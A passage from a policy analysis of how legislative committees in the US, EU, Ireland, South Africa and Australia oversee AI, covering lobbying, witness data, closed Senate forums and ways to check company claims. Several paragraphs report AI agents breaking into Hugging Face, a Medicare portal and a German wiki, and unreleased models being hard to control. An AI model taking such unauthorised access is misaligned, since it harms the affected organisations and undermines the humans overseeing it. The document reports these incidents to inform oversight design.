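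Fuel economy is a similar case. The select committee claimed a "pivotal role" in the energy laws of 2007 and 2008 and noted that Markey was the main House author of the 35-mile-per-gallon standard. Markey had been offering fuel economy amendments since 2001, so he would surely have pursued the standard without the committee.

The committee could still help prepare for legislation. Its *Final Staff Report* lists briefings it gave House staff on energy and climate, and several subjects on which it held the first hearing, including the voluntary carbon offset market. Every member of the select committee also sat on a committee that handled relevant bills, so they could use what they had learned when those bills came up. Without those seats, members would have had far fewer ways to turn the select committee's hearings into law.

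Republicans won the House in November 2010 and did not renew the committee. Energy and Commerce remained, under a Republican chair who opposed a cap on emissions. A new majority may change a standing committee's agenda even though it keeps the committee.

### The European Parliament's special committee

Bargaining between party groups produced the European Parliament's AI committee, AIDA. Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs, reported that the leaders of the three most powerful groups had agreed to set up three special committees. Manfred Weber, who chaired the largest group, mainly wanted one on cancer. Parliament approved AIDA in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41. AIDA's members elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as chair at their first meeting.

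AIDA took 18 months instead of 12. In May 2022, the European Parliament adopted a resolution based on AIDA's findings by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to its *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. The resolution called on the EU to set global standards for AI.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when AIDA, the European Parliament's temporary committee on AI, was halfway through its work. Parliament gave the bill to two standing committees, one for the internal market and one for civil liberties, to handle jointly. AIDA therefore came too late to shape the proposal, and it had no formal part in Parliament's amendments.

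The clearest link between AIDA and the Act is that two of the committee's members later worked on the Act. Tudorache became one of the two members who led Parliament's negotiations on it, on behalf of the civil liberties committee. Axel Voss, the German conservative who wrote AIDA's report, drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion on the Act. Each had spent more than a year hearing evidence on AI before working on the text. This suggests a temporary committee can train the people who later write the law, though both men might have had those roles anyway.

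AIDA's influence on the wording of the Act is much harder to find. Nobody appears to have traced a provision to the committee, and its report endorsed trustworthy AI and more investment in terms broad enough to fit many different laws. In June 2023, Parliament's position added duties for developers of "foundation models", the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. This important change certainly owed little to AIDA, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than six months after Parliament adopted the committee's report. The two standing committees were still working on the bill and could respond, but AIDA no longer existed.

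### Ireland and South Africa

Ireland's committee on AI is temporary and covers every department. Its South African counterpart, the portfolio committee on communications, is permanent and monitors one department, the one writing the national AI policy. Neither committee exists mainly to write laws, but they have different grounds for demanding their governments' attention.

The Irish committee's first interim report, in December 2025, made 85 recommendations after hearings in five separate months. According to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, the committee called for an immediate approach to AI across the whole of government, led by a new national AI Office, and asked to become permanent. Its second report, on 9 June 2026, made 39 recommendations, centred on making the office independent of any department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office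 as August Deadline Looms* (2026).

The government does not appear to have answered the 85 recommendations one by one, but some of what the committee wanted happened. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) dates the AI Office's first appointments to early August. In October the same newspaper reported plans for a Cabinet committee on AI under the Taoiseach, the Irish prime minister. The office is weak evidence of the parliamentary committee's influence, because the government had already planned to open it by August, when parts of the EU's AI Act took effect. The Cabinet committee is slightly stronger evidence because it resembles the approach the parliamentary committee had asked for, though ministers had many other reasons to want one.

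Ireland's enterprise minister sent the outline of the country's AI bill to parliament's committee on enterprise in January, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing by parliament's own researchers (Lynch and Davis, 2026). The committee held four hearings on the outline and on a companion bill about data. The government published the full bill, which has 139 sections, on 19 June, and by 23 June the committee had still not published its report. The Dáil, the lower house, finished debating the bill's general principles on 24 June, according to *Keeping Pace with the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

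The enterprise committee received the draft bill but had little control over what happened to it, because the government set the timetable. This is common in parliamentary systems, where ministers usually command a majority and decide when to bring their bills forward. In such a parliament, not receiving bills weakens a committee less than it would in the US Congress. The Irish parliament also had limited power over AI companies. The bill sets up enforcement in Ireland, but EU law sets AI developers' duties, and officials in Brussels enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

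The government also influences who runs the Irish committee. In June 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, appointed Naoise Ó Cearúil, a member of his own party who had worked in the AI industry, as its chair, according to Fianna Fáil's *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (Brennan, 2026) describes a struggle over the conclusions of the committee's third interim report that October.

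South Africa's committee had a more definite problem to investigate. The government published a draft AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, but the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Malatsi and his senior officials appeared before the committee on 26 May, and he admitted that the department had learned of the problem from the press. The department told members that it had suspended two officials and planned an expert panel and internal rules on using AI, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

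Journalists raised the alarm, and the committee got a public explanation within a month. It had less success with the new draft. In May the department aimed to publish one for comment in January 2027, ITWeb reported. By the end of October the date had moved to March at the earliest (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). In November the officials rewriting the policy told committee members that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, 2026, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*). The committee was by then considering a proposal for a dedicated AI law, which would let it act without waiting for the department.

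The South African committee gets quicker answers because one minister is responsible to it, and it can return to the same question every few months. The Irish committee can ask about schools, courts and hospitals in one inquiry, but no single minister has to answer for all of its recommendations. Overseeing one department does not guarantee its cooperation, though, as the November meeting showed. Two countries are a very small sample, and Ireland was working to an EU deadline that South Africa did not have.

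### Who claims AI in Congress

The Future of Life Institute's May 2026 guide for US congressional staff lists 15 committees with a part in AI policy, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. Two are the permanent select committees on intelligence, and the rest are standing committees. The table groups the committees' claims to jurisdiction by subject.

| Subject | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
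| Testing and technical standards | Commerce | Science |
| Consumer protection | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| Export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Cyber defence of civilian systems | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Courts and intellectual property | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Energy and national laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Commerce; Science |
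| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |

The House and Senate divide the work differently. The Senate Banking Committee oversees the bureau that runs export controls, while the Foreign Affairs Committee does so in the House. A company that wants to discuss chip sales therefore has to deal with two committees whose other work has little overlap.

King's theory predicts that committees will compete for a new subject by drafting bills on it, and the guide lists several overlapping ones. Senate Commerce and House Science each advanced bills to give a federal AI testing body a legal basis. The Senate homeland security committee advanced one that would require developers to test for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. A bipartisan framework in Senate Judiciary proposed licensing the most sophisticated AI. Any of these could lead to oversight of a frontier AI developer,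 but a committee that handles only part of the subject may never examine the whole company. In their 2024 bipartisan roadmap on AI, four senators left this division in place and asked the existing committees to write the laws.

Committees also differ in how easily they can force a company to answer. According to the guide, the chair of the Senate homeland security committee can now issue a subpoena without the consent of the other party's senior member, and the chair of Senate Commerce wanted the same power. A select committee whose resolution required both parties to consent to subpoenas would be weaker than either in a dispute with a company.

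A dispute over a bill in June 2026 shows who decides when several groups claim a say over AI legislation. Jay Obernolte, who had led the House's task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft framework that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair for AI legislation, not to Obernolte, according to the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. The Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft the day it came out, though its co-chair Ted Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself.

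Obernolte probably knew as much about AI as any Republican in the House, but that did not give him control of the party's bill. Lieu's commission had no formal power to stop the draft, though its statement showed that many Democrats would not support the draft. The commission planned to give the Democratic leader its own framework by the end of the year. A body without jurisdiction can have some influence this way, as long as party leaders want its advice.

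### Investigating without the power to legislate

Cole's complaint about the global warming committee rests on the reasonable argument that companies can ignore a committee that cannot write laws, and ministers can ignore its reports. The usual reply is that such a committee is freer to investigate because it has no bill to protect. It need not keep companies friendly or drop a line of questioning in exchange for a vote. It can also spend all its time on inquiries, while a committee with a large bill may spend months on amendments.

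The best evidence for the reply comes from the global warming committee. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. BP, which was leasing the site, first put the leak at 1,000 barrels a day. According to the committee's final report, Markey obtained BP documents dated 27 April that gave the company's "best guess" as 5,758 barrels. At a private briefing he called on 4 May, BP officials admitted that the worst case was 60,000. Markey then pressed BP to release live video of the leak, which appeared on the committee's website on 19 May. Outside scientists who studied the footage warned that the flow could be far larger than BP was saying. Government scientists later estimated that the flow had begun at 62,000 barrels a day.

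The investigation also compared the emergency plans of five major oil companies and found them about 90% identical. Four of the plans mentioned protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years.

The investigators compared a company's public statements with its private documents and gave outside experts the evidence to make their own estimates. None of this required a petroleum engineer on the committee. A committee could check an AI developer's statements about its models in the same way if it could get the internal documents.

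This example calls for caution because the account is the committee's own, and because the committee investigated jointly with the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that Markey also chaired. BP was therefore dealing with a chairman who could write oil drilling law as well as hold hearings on it. The video might have appeared just as quickly without the global warming committee, and it is hard to say what the committee added beyond staff and a popular website.

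The follow-up was weaker than the investigation. The House voted 420 to 1 to give a presidential commission on the spill subpoena power, but the Senate blocked the bill. BP had promised $500 million for independent research after Markey called for such a fund, but it had paid out only $40 million when the committee wrote its final report in December 2010. The committee, which had pressed for the money, closed within weeks, so only other committees could ask about the remaining $460 million.

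Select committees have freedom to investigate, but the evidence for this comes from a case in which the chair also sat on a legislative committee and the subject received heavy news coverage. A select committee on AI would have similar advantages in the weeks after a serious incident. In quieter months, a committee like the one proposed for January 2027, which has met some resistance in Congress, would depend much more on members who also sat on the committees that receive bills.

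## How far committees depend on AI companies for information

A committee depends on a company when it has no way to find out that the company's information is wrong. Overseers normally use information from the companies they watch, and often have nowhere else to start. Markey's committee got most of its evidence about the Deepwater Horizon leak from BP, but it did not depend on the company because it could check BP's account.

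By that test, a committee can depend on a company for one fact and not for another. Anyone with an account can check how a released chatbot answers a question, but only people the developer gives access can check how an unreleased model behaved in the company's own tests. Research on lobbying partly supports the fear that short-lived committees depend on industry more often than standing ones do.

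### Lobbying as free labour

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbying subsidizes the work of legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. A legislator wants progress on many issues but has too little time and staff to work on all of them. A lobbyist works full time on one or two and can provide policy analysis, news of what other members are planning, or a draft amendment. This help doesn't change the legislator's opinions, but more work gets done on the lobbyist's issue. Hall and Deardorff doubted the common explanation that interest groups trade campaign money for votes, because lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, also found the vote-trading explanation inconsistent with much of the evidence and offered the subsidy theory as an alternative.

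Help works best for the lobbyist when the legislator has to match it with their own time. Suppose a member works 100 hours a month and spends 20 of them on AI. If a company did those 20 hours of work, a member with unchanged priorities would put 4 of the freed hours back into AI and the other 16 elsewhere. If the company instead added an hour of help for each hour the member spent on AI, the same 20 hours would produce 40 hours' worth of work. These numbers are illustrative, but Hall and Deardorff draw the same contrast between a simple grant and a matching grant, and think matching grants describe lobbying better.

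Hall and Miler tested the theory on a case of oversight. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency was tightening its limits on smog and soot, and the House Commerce Committee was questioning the agency. Hall and Miler interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists and asked how often they had contacted each of the committee's 51 members. Industry lobbyists made about twice as many contacts as health and environmental groups, and they contacted firm allies more than three times as often as uncommitted members and almost six times as often as opponents. The more help allies received, the more criticisms of the rule they raised in hearings and letters. Health groups got the same kind of response from their allies with much less money. This is a single case, and lobbyists may have favoured members who were going to speak up anyway, though Hall and Miler found no sign of that in their statistical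 checks.

The theory predicts that members of an AI committee who sympathise with either the companies or safety campaigners will arrive with good questions. Members in the middle, who would be best placed to test both cases, can expect the least help. The Future of Life Institute's guide for congressional staff is a subsidy from the campaigners' side. When the deputy chair of Australia's joint committee asked Toby Walsh why he had not sent tough questions for OpenAI, the deputy chair was complaining that he had not received such a subsidy.

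A temporary committee might attract less lobbying than a standing one. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to favour allies who can get the most done, such as the leaders of the committee with jurisdiction. A company with limited staff would rather help the chair of Energy and Commerce than the chair of a committee that cannot report a bill. But campaigners have the same reason to favour standing committees, and a temporary committee has fewer staff of its own to make up for the lost help.

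### The committee as a go-between

Committees often get information from lobbyists and pass it on to the chamber, so it can be distorted at both steps. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* models this process. In the model, the chamber chooses the committee's policy leaning and whether chamber members may amend the committee's bill. The best choice depends on how far the lobbyist's preferences are from the chamber's.

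| Distance between lobbyist and chamber | Best committee | Best rule for its bill |
|---|---|---|
| Small | One that wants exactly what the lobbyist wants | Closed |
| Intermediate | One that leans partway toward the lobbyist | Closed |
| Large | One that leans against the lobbyist | Open |

A committee that agrees with the lobbyist hears the truth, because the lobbyist gains nothing by misleading it, but the resulting policy is tilted in the lobbyist's direction. In the earlier example of the informational theory, a chamber that knew nothing had an average loss of 0.0833. If a committee shared a lobbyist's bias of 0.1 and always got its way, the chamber's loss would be 0.1², or 0.01. At a bias of 0.3 the loss would be 0.09, and the chamber would do better to stay ignorant. This arithmetic is simpler than the published model, but it shows why a committee friendly to the lobbyist is useful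 to the chamber only when the chamber's preferences are close to the lobbyist's.

AI companies and legislators both want a workable way to report security flaws, and a committee on good terms with the companies may learn more about how to design one. They disagree much more about whether a company should have to delay a profitable model, and on that question a sceptical committee would serve the chamber better. A temporary committee with a narrow task can have members who suit that task, whereas a standing committee has to handle both kinds of question with the same people.

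However, scepticism can make companies less forthcoming. In *The messenger game*, another model of committees as go-betweens, interest groups withhold their most precise information from a committee they expect to misrepresent it. An AI committee with a reputation for hostility would get vaguer answers from companies unless it could compel better ones.

### Who testifies before Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, provides the fullest evidence on where committees get their information. It covers 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 and the 755,540 witnesses who spoke at them, sorted into 18 types by employer or organisation. Federal officials were the largest group, at a quarter of all witnesses. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together supplied about 17%, and think tanks and universities about half that.

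Ban and colleagues then looked at nearly 31,000 House legislative hearings, a category that excludes oversight hearings and investigations. They compared hearings on a specific bill with hearings where no bill was under discussion, adjusting for committee, subject and period.

| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses, 1960–2018 | Average share at House legislative hearings | Change when the hearing considers a bill |
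|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% | 34.8% | −7.6 points |
| Members of Congress and congressional agencies | 9.8% | 7.7% | +6.2 points |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | 7.8% | +3.1 points |
| Corporations | 8.9% | 8.1% | −1.6 points |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | 9.3% | −1.9 points |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | 5.7% | +1.9 points |
| Unions | 2.3% | 2.2% | +0.6 points |

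Committees hear more from researchers and officials while they are still exploring a subject. Once they have a bill to defend, they turn to groups whose members it will affect. Researchers' share is 1.9 points higher when there is no bill, which is about a fifth of their average share. Corporations also appear more often when there is no bill, but trade associations appear less often, so the total business share hardly changes.

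Some kinds of witness bring more analysis than others. Ban and colleagues counted how often witnesses used words that suggest evidence or reasoning, such as "data", "estimate" and "percent". Officials and researchers used them most, and private citizens and religious groups least. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of them than private citizens did. The measure is crude, since a witness can use these words and still be wrong, but it agreed fairly well with two research assistants' judgements of which passages were more analytical.

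The data cover standing committees, so they are only indirect evidence about temporary ones. Most temporary committees have no bill to consider. If they behave like standing committees in the same position, they should hear from relatively more researchers and officials, which would make them less dependent on companies. But a temporary committee may have no contacts among researchers, and it may want famous chief executives as witnesses to get attention. The comparison between hearings also leaves out investigations, which are the main work of many temporary committees. A list of witnesses does not include private briefings, where companies can say more and nobody else is there to contradict them.

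Committees may also invite researchers without learning from them. *Scientists in Congress*, by the same three political scientists, examines how members question witnesses from universities and think tanks. Members of both parties grandstanded more, using their time to make political points, when questioning these witnesses, particularly on polarised subjects. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis. AI safety has supporters in both parties, which may help, but heavy television coverage of a select committee would give members a strong incentive to make speeches.

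### What Congress lost in 1995

In 1972 Congress created its own advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study new technologies and advise on scientific questions. Committees could ask the OTA for a report, though individual members could not. Committees also relied on its staff to help them sort through competing expert opinions. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, under its new Republican majority.

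Ban and colleagues used the OTA's closure to test how in-house expertise affects committees. The House science committee and Energy and Commerce had used the OTA most, while others, such as Small Business, had hardly used it. Before 1995, the share of research witnesses followed much the same trend in the two heaviest-using committees as in the others. In the 1995–96 Congress, the share in those two committees fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to the others. The gap was 1.7 points in the next Congress and 3.7 in the one after. Research witnesses had averaged 7.3% before the closure, so even the smallest gap amounts to a fall of about 24%.

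After losing their advisers, these committees invited fewer outside experts rather than more, probably because the House had cut committee staff at the same time, leaving nobody to identify good experts, persuade them to testify and prepare members to question them. The evidence covers only two committees, and their new Republican chairs may simply have preferred other witnesses. But the decline lasted through three Congresses, so a brief upheaval after the change of majority is unlikely to explain it.

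In *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), an article about their book on hearings, Ban and colleagues conclude that committees can engage with more experts when party leaders give them more resources. By this reasoning, a temporary committee should first hire staff who know the field, because they make outside experts more useful. Congress has partly replaced the Office of Technology Assessment with a science and technology team, created in 2019, at its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. A temporary committee could ask that team for a briefing, but a full study can take a year or more.

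### The Senate's closed forums

In 2023 four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, tried to learn about AI through the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group rather than a committee. The group held three briefings for senators that summer, one of them classified, and nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" that autumn on subjects including jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. More than 150 experts took part in the forums, or about 17 per forum, compared with roughly ten witnesses at an average House hearing.

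The working group wanted each forum to include people from across the industry and outside it. It held the first forum in September 2023.

| Type of participant | Examples from the first forum |
|---|---|
| AI developers | The heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta |
| Suppliers of chips and other components | The head of Nvidia |
| Researchers | Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley |
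| Unions | Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation |
| Civil rights groups | Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |

The working group published the participants' names and written statements. It argued that a private discussion would be more candid and that experts could challenge one another in front of senators. This is a real check on companies' claims, because a researcher in the room can correct a chief executive immediately. At ordinary hearings, companies often testify on separate panels from their critics.

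Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected to the Senate taking private advice from companies it might regulate. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators in the audience could not question the guests directly. The format also made later oversight harder, because the participants were not under oath and, without a public transcript, nobody could hold a company to what its chief executive had said.

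The most specific request in the working group's May 2024 roadmap was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. That figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that Congress had set up and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had chaired. Schmidt also attended the first forum. On high-risk uses of AI, the roadmap mostly encouraged committees to look for gaps in existing law and consider whether new rules were needed, although it did say regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce the law.

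None of this proves the companies wrote the roadmap. Universities and government laboratories also wanted the research money, and two Democrats and two Republicans would have agreed on spending more easily than on regulation, whoever had advised them. But the target shows how a number from a body led by someone from the industry can reach the Senate as an official commission's finding.

### What only the companies know

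The 2023 forums mostly covered technology that the public could see. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released. Some consider the problem fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down.

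A committee that tests only public products would therefore be studying the wrong models. It also could not tell from press reports how bad the internal results were, because worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to journalists. It could ask each company for a list of its unreleased models, the results of its tests on them and the number of staff who use them, but only the companies would know whether the answers were complete.

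Unreleased models have already affected outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, said on 24 July that the models involved included "an internal prototype". iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. The theories of lobbying assume that the company knows the facts and chooses how much to reveal, but by these accounts Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did.

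The breach in Australia took longer to emerge. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, on 10 September, 12 weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Parliament created its joint committee on AI between those dates, so for the first three weeks of their inquiry into AI companies, the members could not have known about a major AI incident in their own country.

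*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. Kobie (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to say so. The government was also slow, and the public heard about the breach some two weeks after the notification. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

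OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A committee should be able to check this with Services Australia, which should have its own logs of who opened which files. Agencies and companies that suffer an incident are a good source of independent information, but only if they know it happened. In December 2025 Services Australia had no legal power to make outside organisations tell it about breaches involving the credentials it issues, such as Medicare numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That gap concerned stolen data, not AI, but it also left a government relying on others to report a problem.

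In a similar case, Nolan (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Some of Reuters' information came from unnamed OpenAI employees who had known about the hijacking for weeks. None of these incidents first came to light in a parliamentary hearing.

### Ways to check what a company says

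Committees can check a company's account in at least five ways, most of which a temporary committee can use within weeks. These methods differ in who can obstruct them.

| Check | What it can reveal | Who can obstruct it | Use in a temporary committee's first months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Internal documents and sworn testimony | The company, by negotiating or going to court | Quick to issue, slow to enforce |
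| Government testers | How a model behaves | The developer, which grants access, and ministers, who control the agency | Good, as witnesses |
| Whistleblowers | Warnings and disputes inside the company | Employers, through contracts or fear of dismissal | Good, if someone comes forward |
| Independent advisers | Whether an answer makes sense | Few people, but advisers see only what the committee can get | Good |
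| AI tools | Contradictions in large sets of documents | The company that supplies the tool | Immediate, with precautions |

A subpoena is formally the strongest of these, but a committee can issue one only if its founding resolution allows it. If a company refuses to comply, a US committee normally needs a vote of the chamber and then has to wait for prosecutors or a court. A company can also negotiate over every document until a temporary committee dissolves. In December 2022 the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol withdrew its subpoena to Donald Trump because it was about to dissolve. Australian committees cannot compel witnesses who are overseas, where the leaders of the largest AI companies live. A temporary committee should therefore send its most important demands in its first few weeks. Experienced staff are most valuable then, because the committee does not yet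 understand the subject well.

Subpoenas also produce only what somebody wrote down. To find out how a model behaves, a committee needs testers with access to it, such as those at the UK's AISI. Their reports are the best independent evidence available, and a committee can invite them to testify from the start. But testers depend on the companies too, as AISI found when it could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. AISI's American equivalent is part of the Commerce Department, so in January its staff will answer to a Republican administration while Democrats run the committees. Ban and colleagues found that under divided government, federal officials' share of witnesses at House legislative hearings fell by 2.6 percentage points, and by more on subjects the president prioritised. Researchers' share rose by about two points. A Democratic select committee that followed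 this pattern would hear less from the government's own testers, who know things that university researchers do not.

Whistleblowers can tell a committee what to ask for in its subpoenas. A committee can set up a confidential channel in its first week, and the anonymous comments to reporters suggest that some employees are willing to talk despite the risk. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to punish safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but protection elsewhere is less consistent. Someone who fears dismissal may also prefer a standing committee, because it will still exist if the company retaliates a year later. One employee's account can be mistaken, or describe a dispute that the company settled sensibly, so committee staff need to find documents or a second witness before members repeat it in public.

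Independent advisers are the easiest help to get, if they really are independent. Many academics who study advanced AI have worked for its developers, hold grants from them or use computing power the developers donate. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove much of the available knowledge. Advisers can declare their interests, and a committee can use several with ties to different companies, since a former Google researcher has little reason to protect OpenAI. Paid advisers also make members less reliant on lobbyists, because they do the same kind of work but, unlike lobbyists, don't choose which members to help.

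AI tools can save a small staff a lot of time. A model can read thousands of pages overnight and list every place where two memos disagree. In 2025, the US House began offering its staff Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built largely on OpenAI's models. A committee that used such a tool to investigate OpenAI would be relying on a product whose maker had an interest in the result. Even if the model were unbiased, the committee might be sending its questions and confidential evidence through a company it was investigating or one of that company's partners.

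Staff can reduce these risks by using a rival company's model, or one that the legislature runs on its own computers. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, already includes a review by Claude, so a committee that asked Claude to assess the report would get little independent information. Staff can also give the same documents to two unrelated models and read the passages on which their answers differ. A person still makes the final check by reading the original memo.

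### Members' own ties to the industry

Legislators may have their own reasons to go easy on AI companies. Shaw and Moore (2025), in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies*, looked at the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission on the day it began. Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair, owned technology shares worth up to tens of millions of dollars, some of them in companies that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Earlier that year he helped introduce a bill that would let financial firms try out AI products under looser rules. Zoe Lofgren had received more money from the internet industry over the years than all but one other House Democrat then in office.

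Gottheimer has said that an outside manager handles his investments without his involvement. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, where many donors to any local politician work in technology, so it is hard to separate donations from ordinary constituency support. The commission also rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft to suspend state AI laws. This is some evidence against the simple view that shares and donations decide a member's position, though rejecting the draft was also the easier choice within the party.

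Studies of campaign money give some support to these replies. In the 1997 clean air dispute, more than half of the House Commerce Committee's members had received at least $30,000 from groups opposed to the new rules. Hall and Miler found that, after accounting for lobbyists' direct help, these contributions did not explain who spoke up for industry. Hall and Deardorff cite an estimate that farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 for each vote they won on the 1985 farm bill, too little to plausibly buy a vote.

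Both findings predate the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling that let companies spend without limit on elections through independent groups. AI investors and executives launched one such group in 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Spending on that scale can influence who gets elected, an effect that studies of sitting members' behavior would miss. Share ownership is a separate issue because a member who owns shares in a company stands to lose money if oversight hurts it.

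Party leaders who set up a temporary committee can choose members without large technology holdings, or ask members to sell those holdings before they join. This is harder on a standing committee, where members already have their seats. But the members who know most about AI often come from districts with many technology companies or from careers in the industry. Gottheimer, for example, worked at Microsoft before he entered Congress. Leaving such members off would make the committee less knowledgeable and so more dependent on the companies.

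## Temporary committees that became permanent

A committee that lasts can hire its own specialists and gain legal rights to information, which makes it less dependent on the people it oversees. A chamber can start with a temporary committee and make it permanent if that proves necessary. The US Congress did this for atomic energy, space and intelligence, and the lower house of the Dutch parliament did it for digital policy.

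| Subject | Temporary committee | Permanent committee | Time between them | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Senate special committee, October 1945 | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, August 1946 | 9 months | Congress abolished it in 1977 |
| Space (Senate) | Special committee, February 1958 | Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, July 1958 | 5½ months | The Senate abolished it in 1977 |
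| Space (House) | Select committee, March 1958 | Committee on Science and Astronautics, July 1958 | 4½ months | Continues under another name |
| Intelligence (Senate) | Church Committee, January 1975 | Select Committee on Intelligence, May 1976 | 16 months | Continues |
| Digital policy (Netherlands) | Committee on the digital future, July 2019 | Standing committee on digital affairs, 2021 | About two years | Still at work in 2025 |

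### Atomic energy

In September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a joint committee to study atomic energy. The Senate agreed, but President Truman's allies in the House let the proposal die. The Senate then created its own 11-member special committee on 22 October. It could report bills, which was unusual for a temporary committee, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of the permanent committee that followed. Vandenberg had argued against a larger committee because he thought the executive would hesitate to trust it with secrets.

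The House gave atomic energy to its standing committee on military affairs, which worked closely with the War Department. In November 1945 the committee approved a bill, drafted by the department, that leaned heavily toward military control. The Senate's temporary special committee, under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, held hearings into the following spring and wrote a bill for a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. McMahon's bill became law on 1 August 1946. It helped that Truman had turned against the War Department's bill, which limited his power to dismiss the commissioners.

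The same law created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Eight of its first nine senators had sat on the special committee, so the Senate kept almost all of what its members had learned. The nine House members had no such background.

The law sent every bill on atomic energy to the Joint Committee and required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could hire as many experts as it thought necessary and averaged about 20 staff, when most standing committees could have four professionals and six clerks. A seat did not count against the Senate's limits on committee assignments, so members had little reason to leave. Four of the 18 members in 1961 had served since 1946, and two of them, Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, were still serving in 1973.

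Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service draws on heavily, describe the committee as fairly passive until late 1949. In the 1950s it gained the right to information from the Defense Department, the authority to classify its own documents, and a 30-day waiting period in which it could object to certain decisions.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's right to information worked because the committee could punish officials who ignored it. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, withheld some information, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser. Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him, and Strauss declined another term in 1958. The committee's senators confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. The intelligence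 committees of the 1970s received the same right in the same words, yet in 2004 the commission investigating the 11 September attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional".

### Space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. That night Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began arranging an inquiry by a subcommittee on military preparedness that he chaired. The subcommittee heard 73 witnesses, and by January senators were introducing bills that would have given responsibility for space to several committees. On 5 February 1958 Johnson proposed a special committee to write the space legislation and take over these bills. The Senate approved it the next day.

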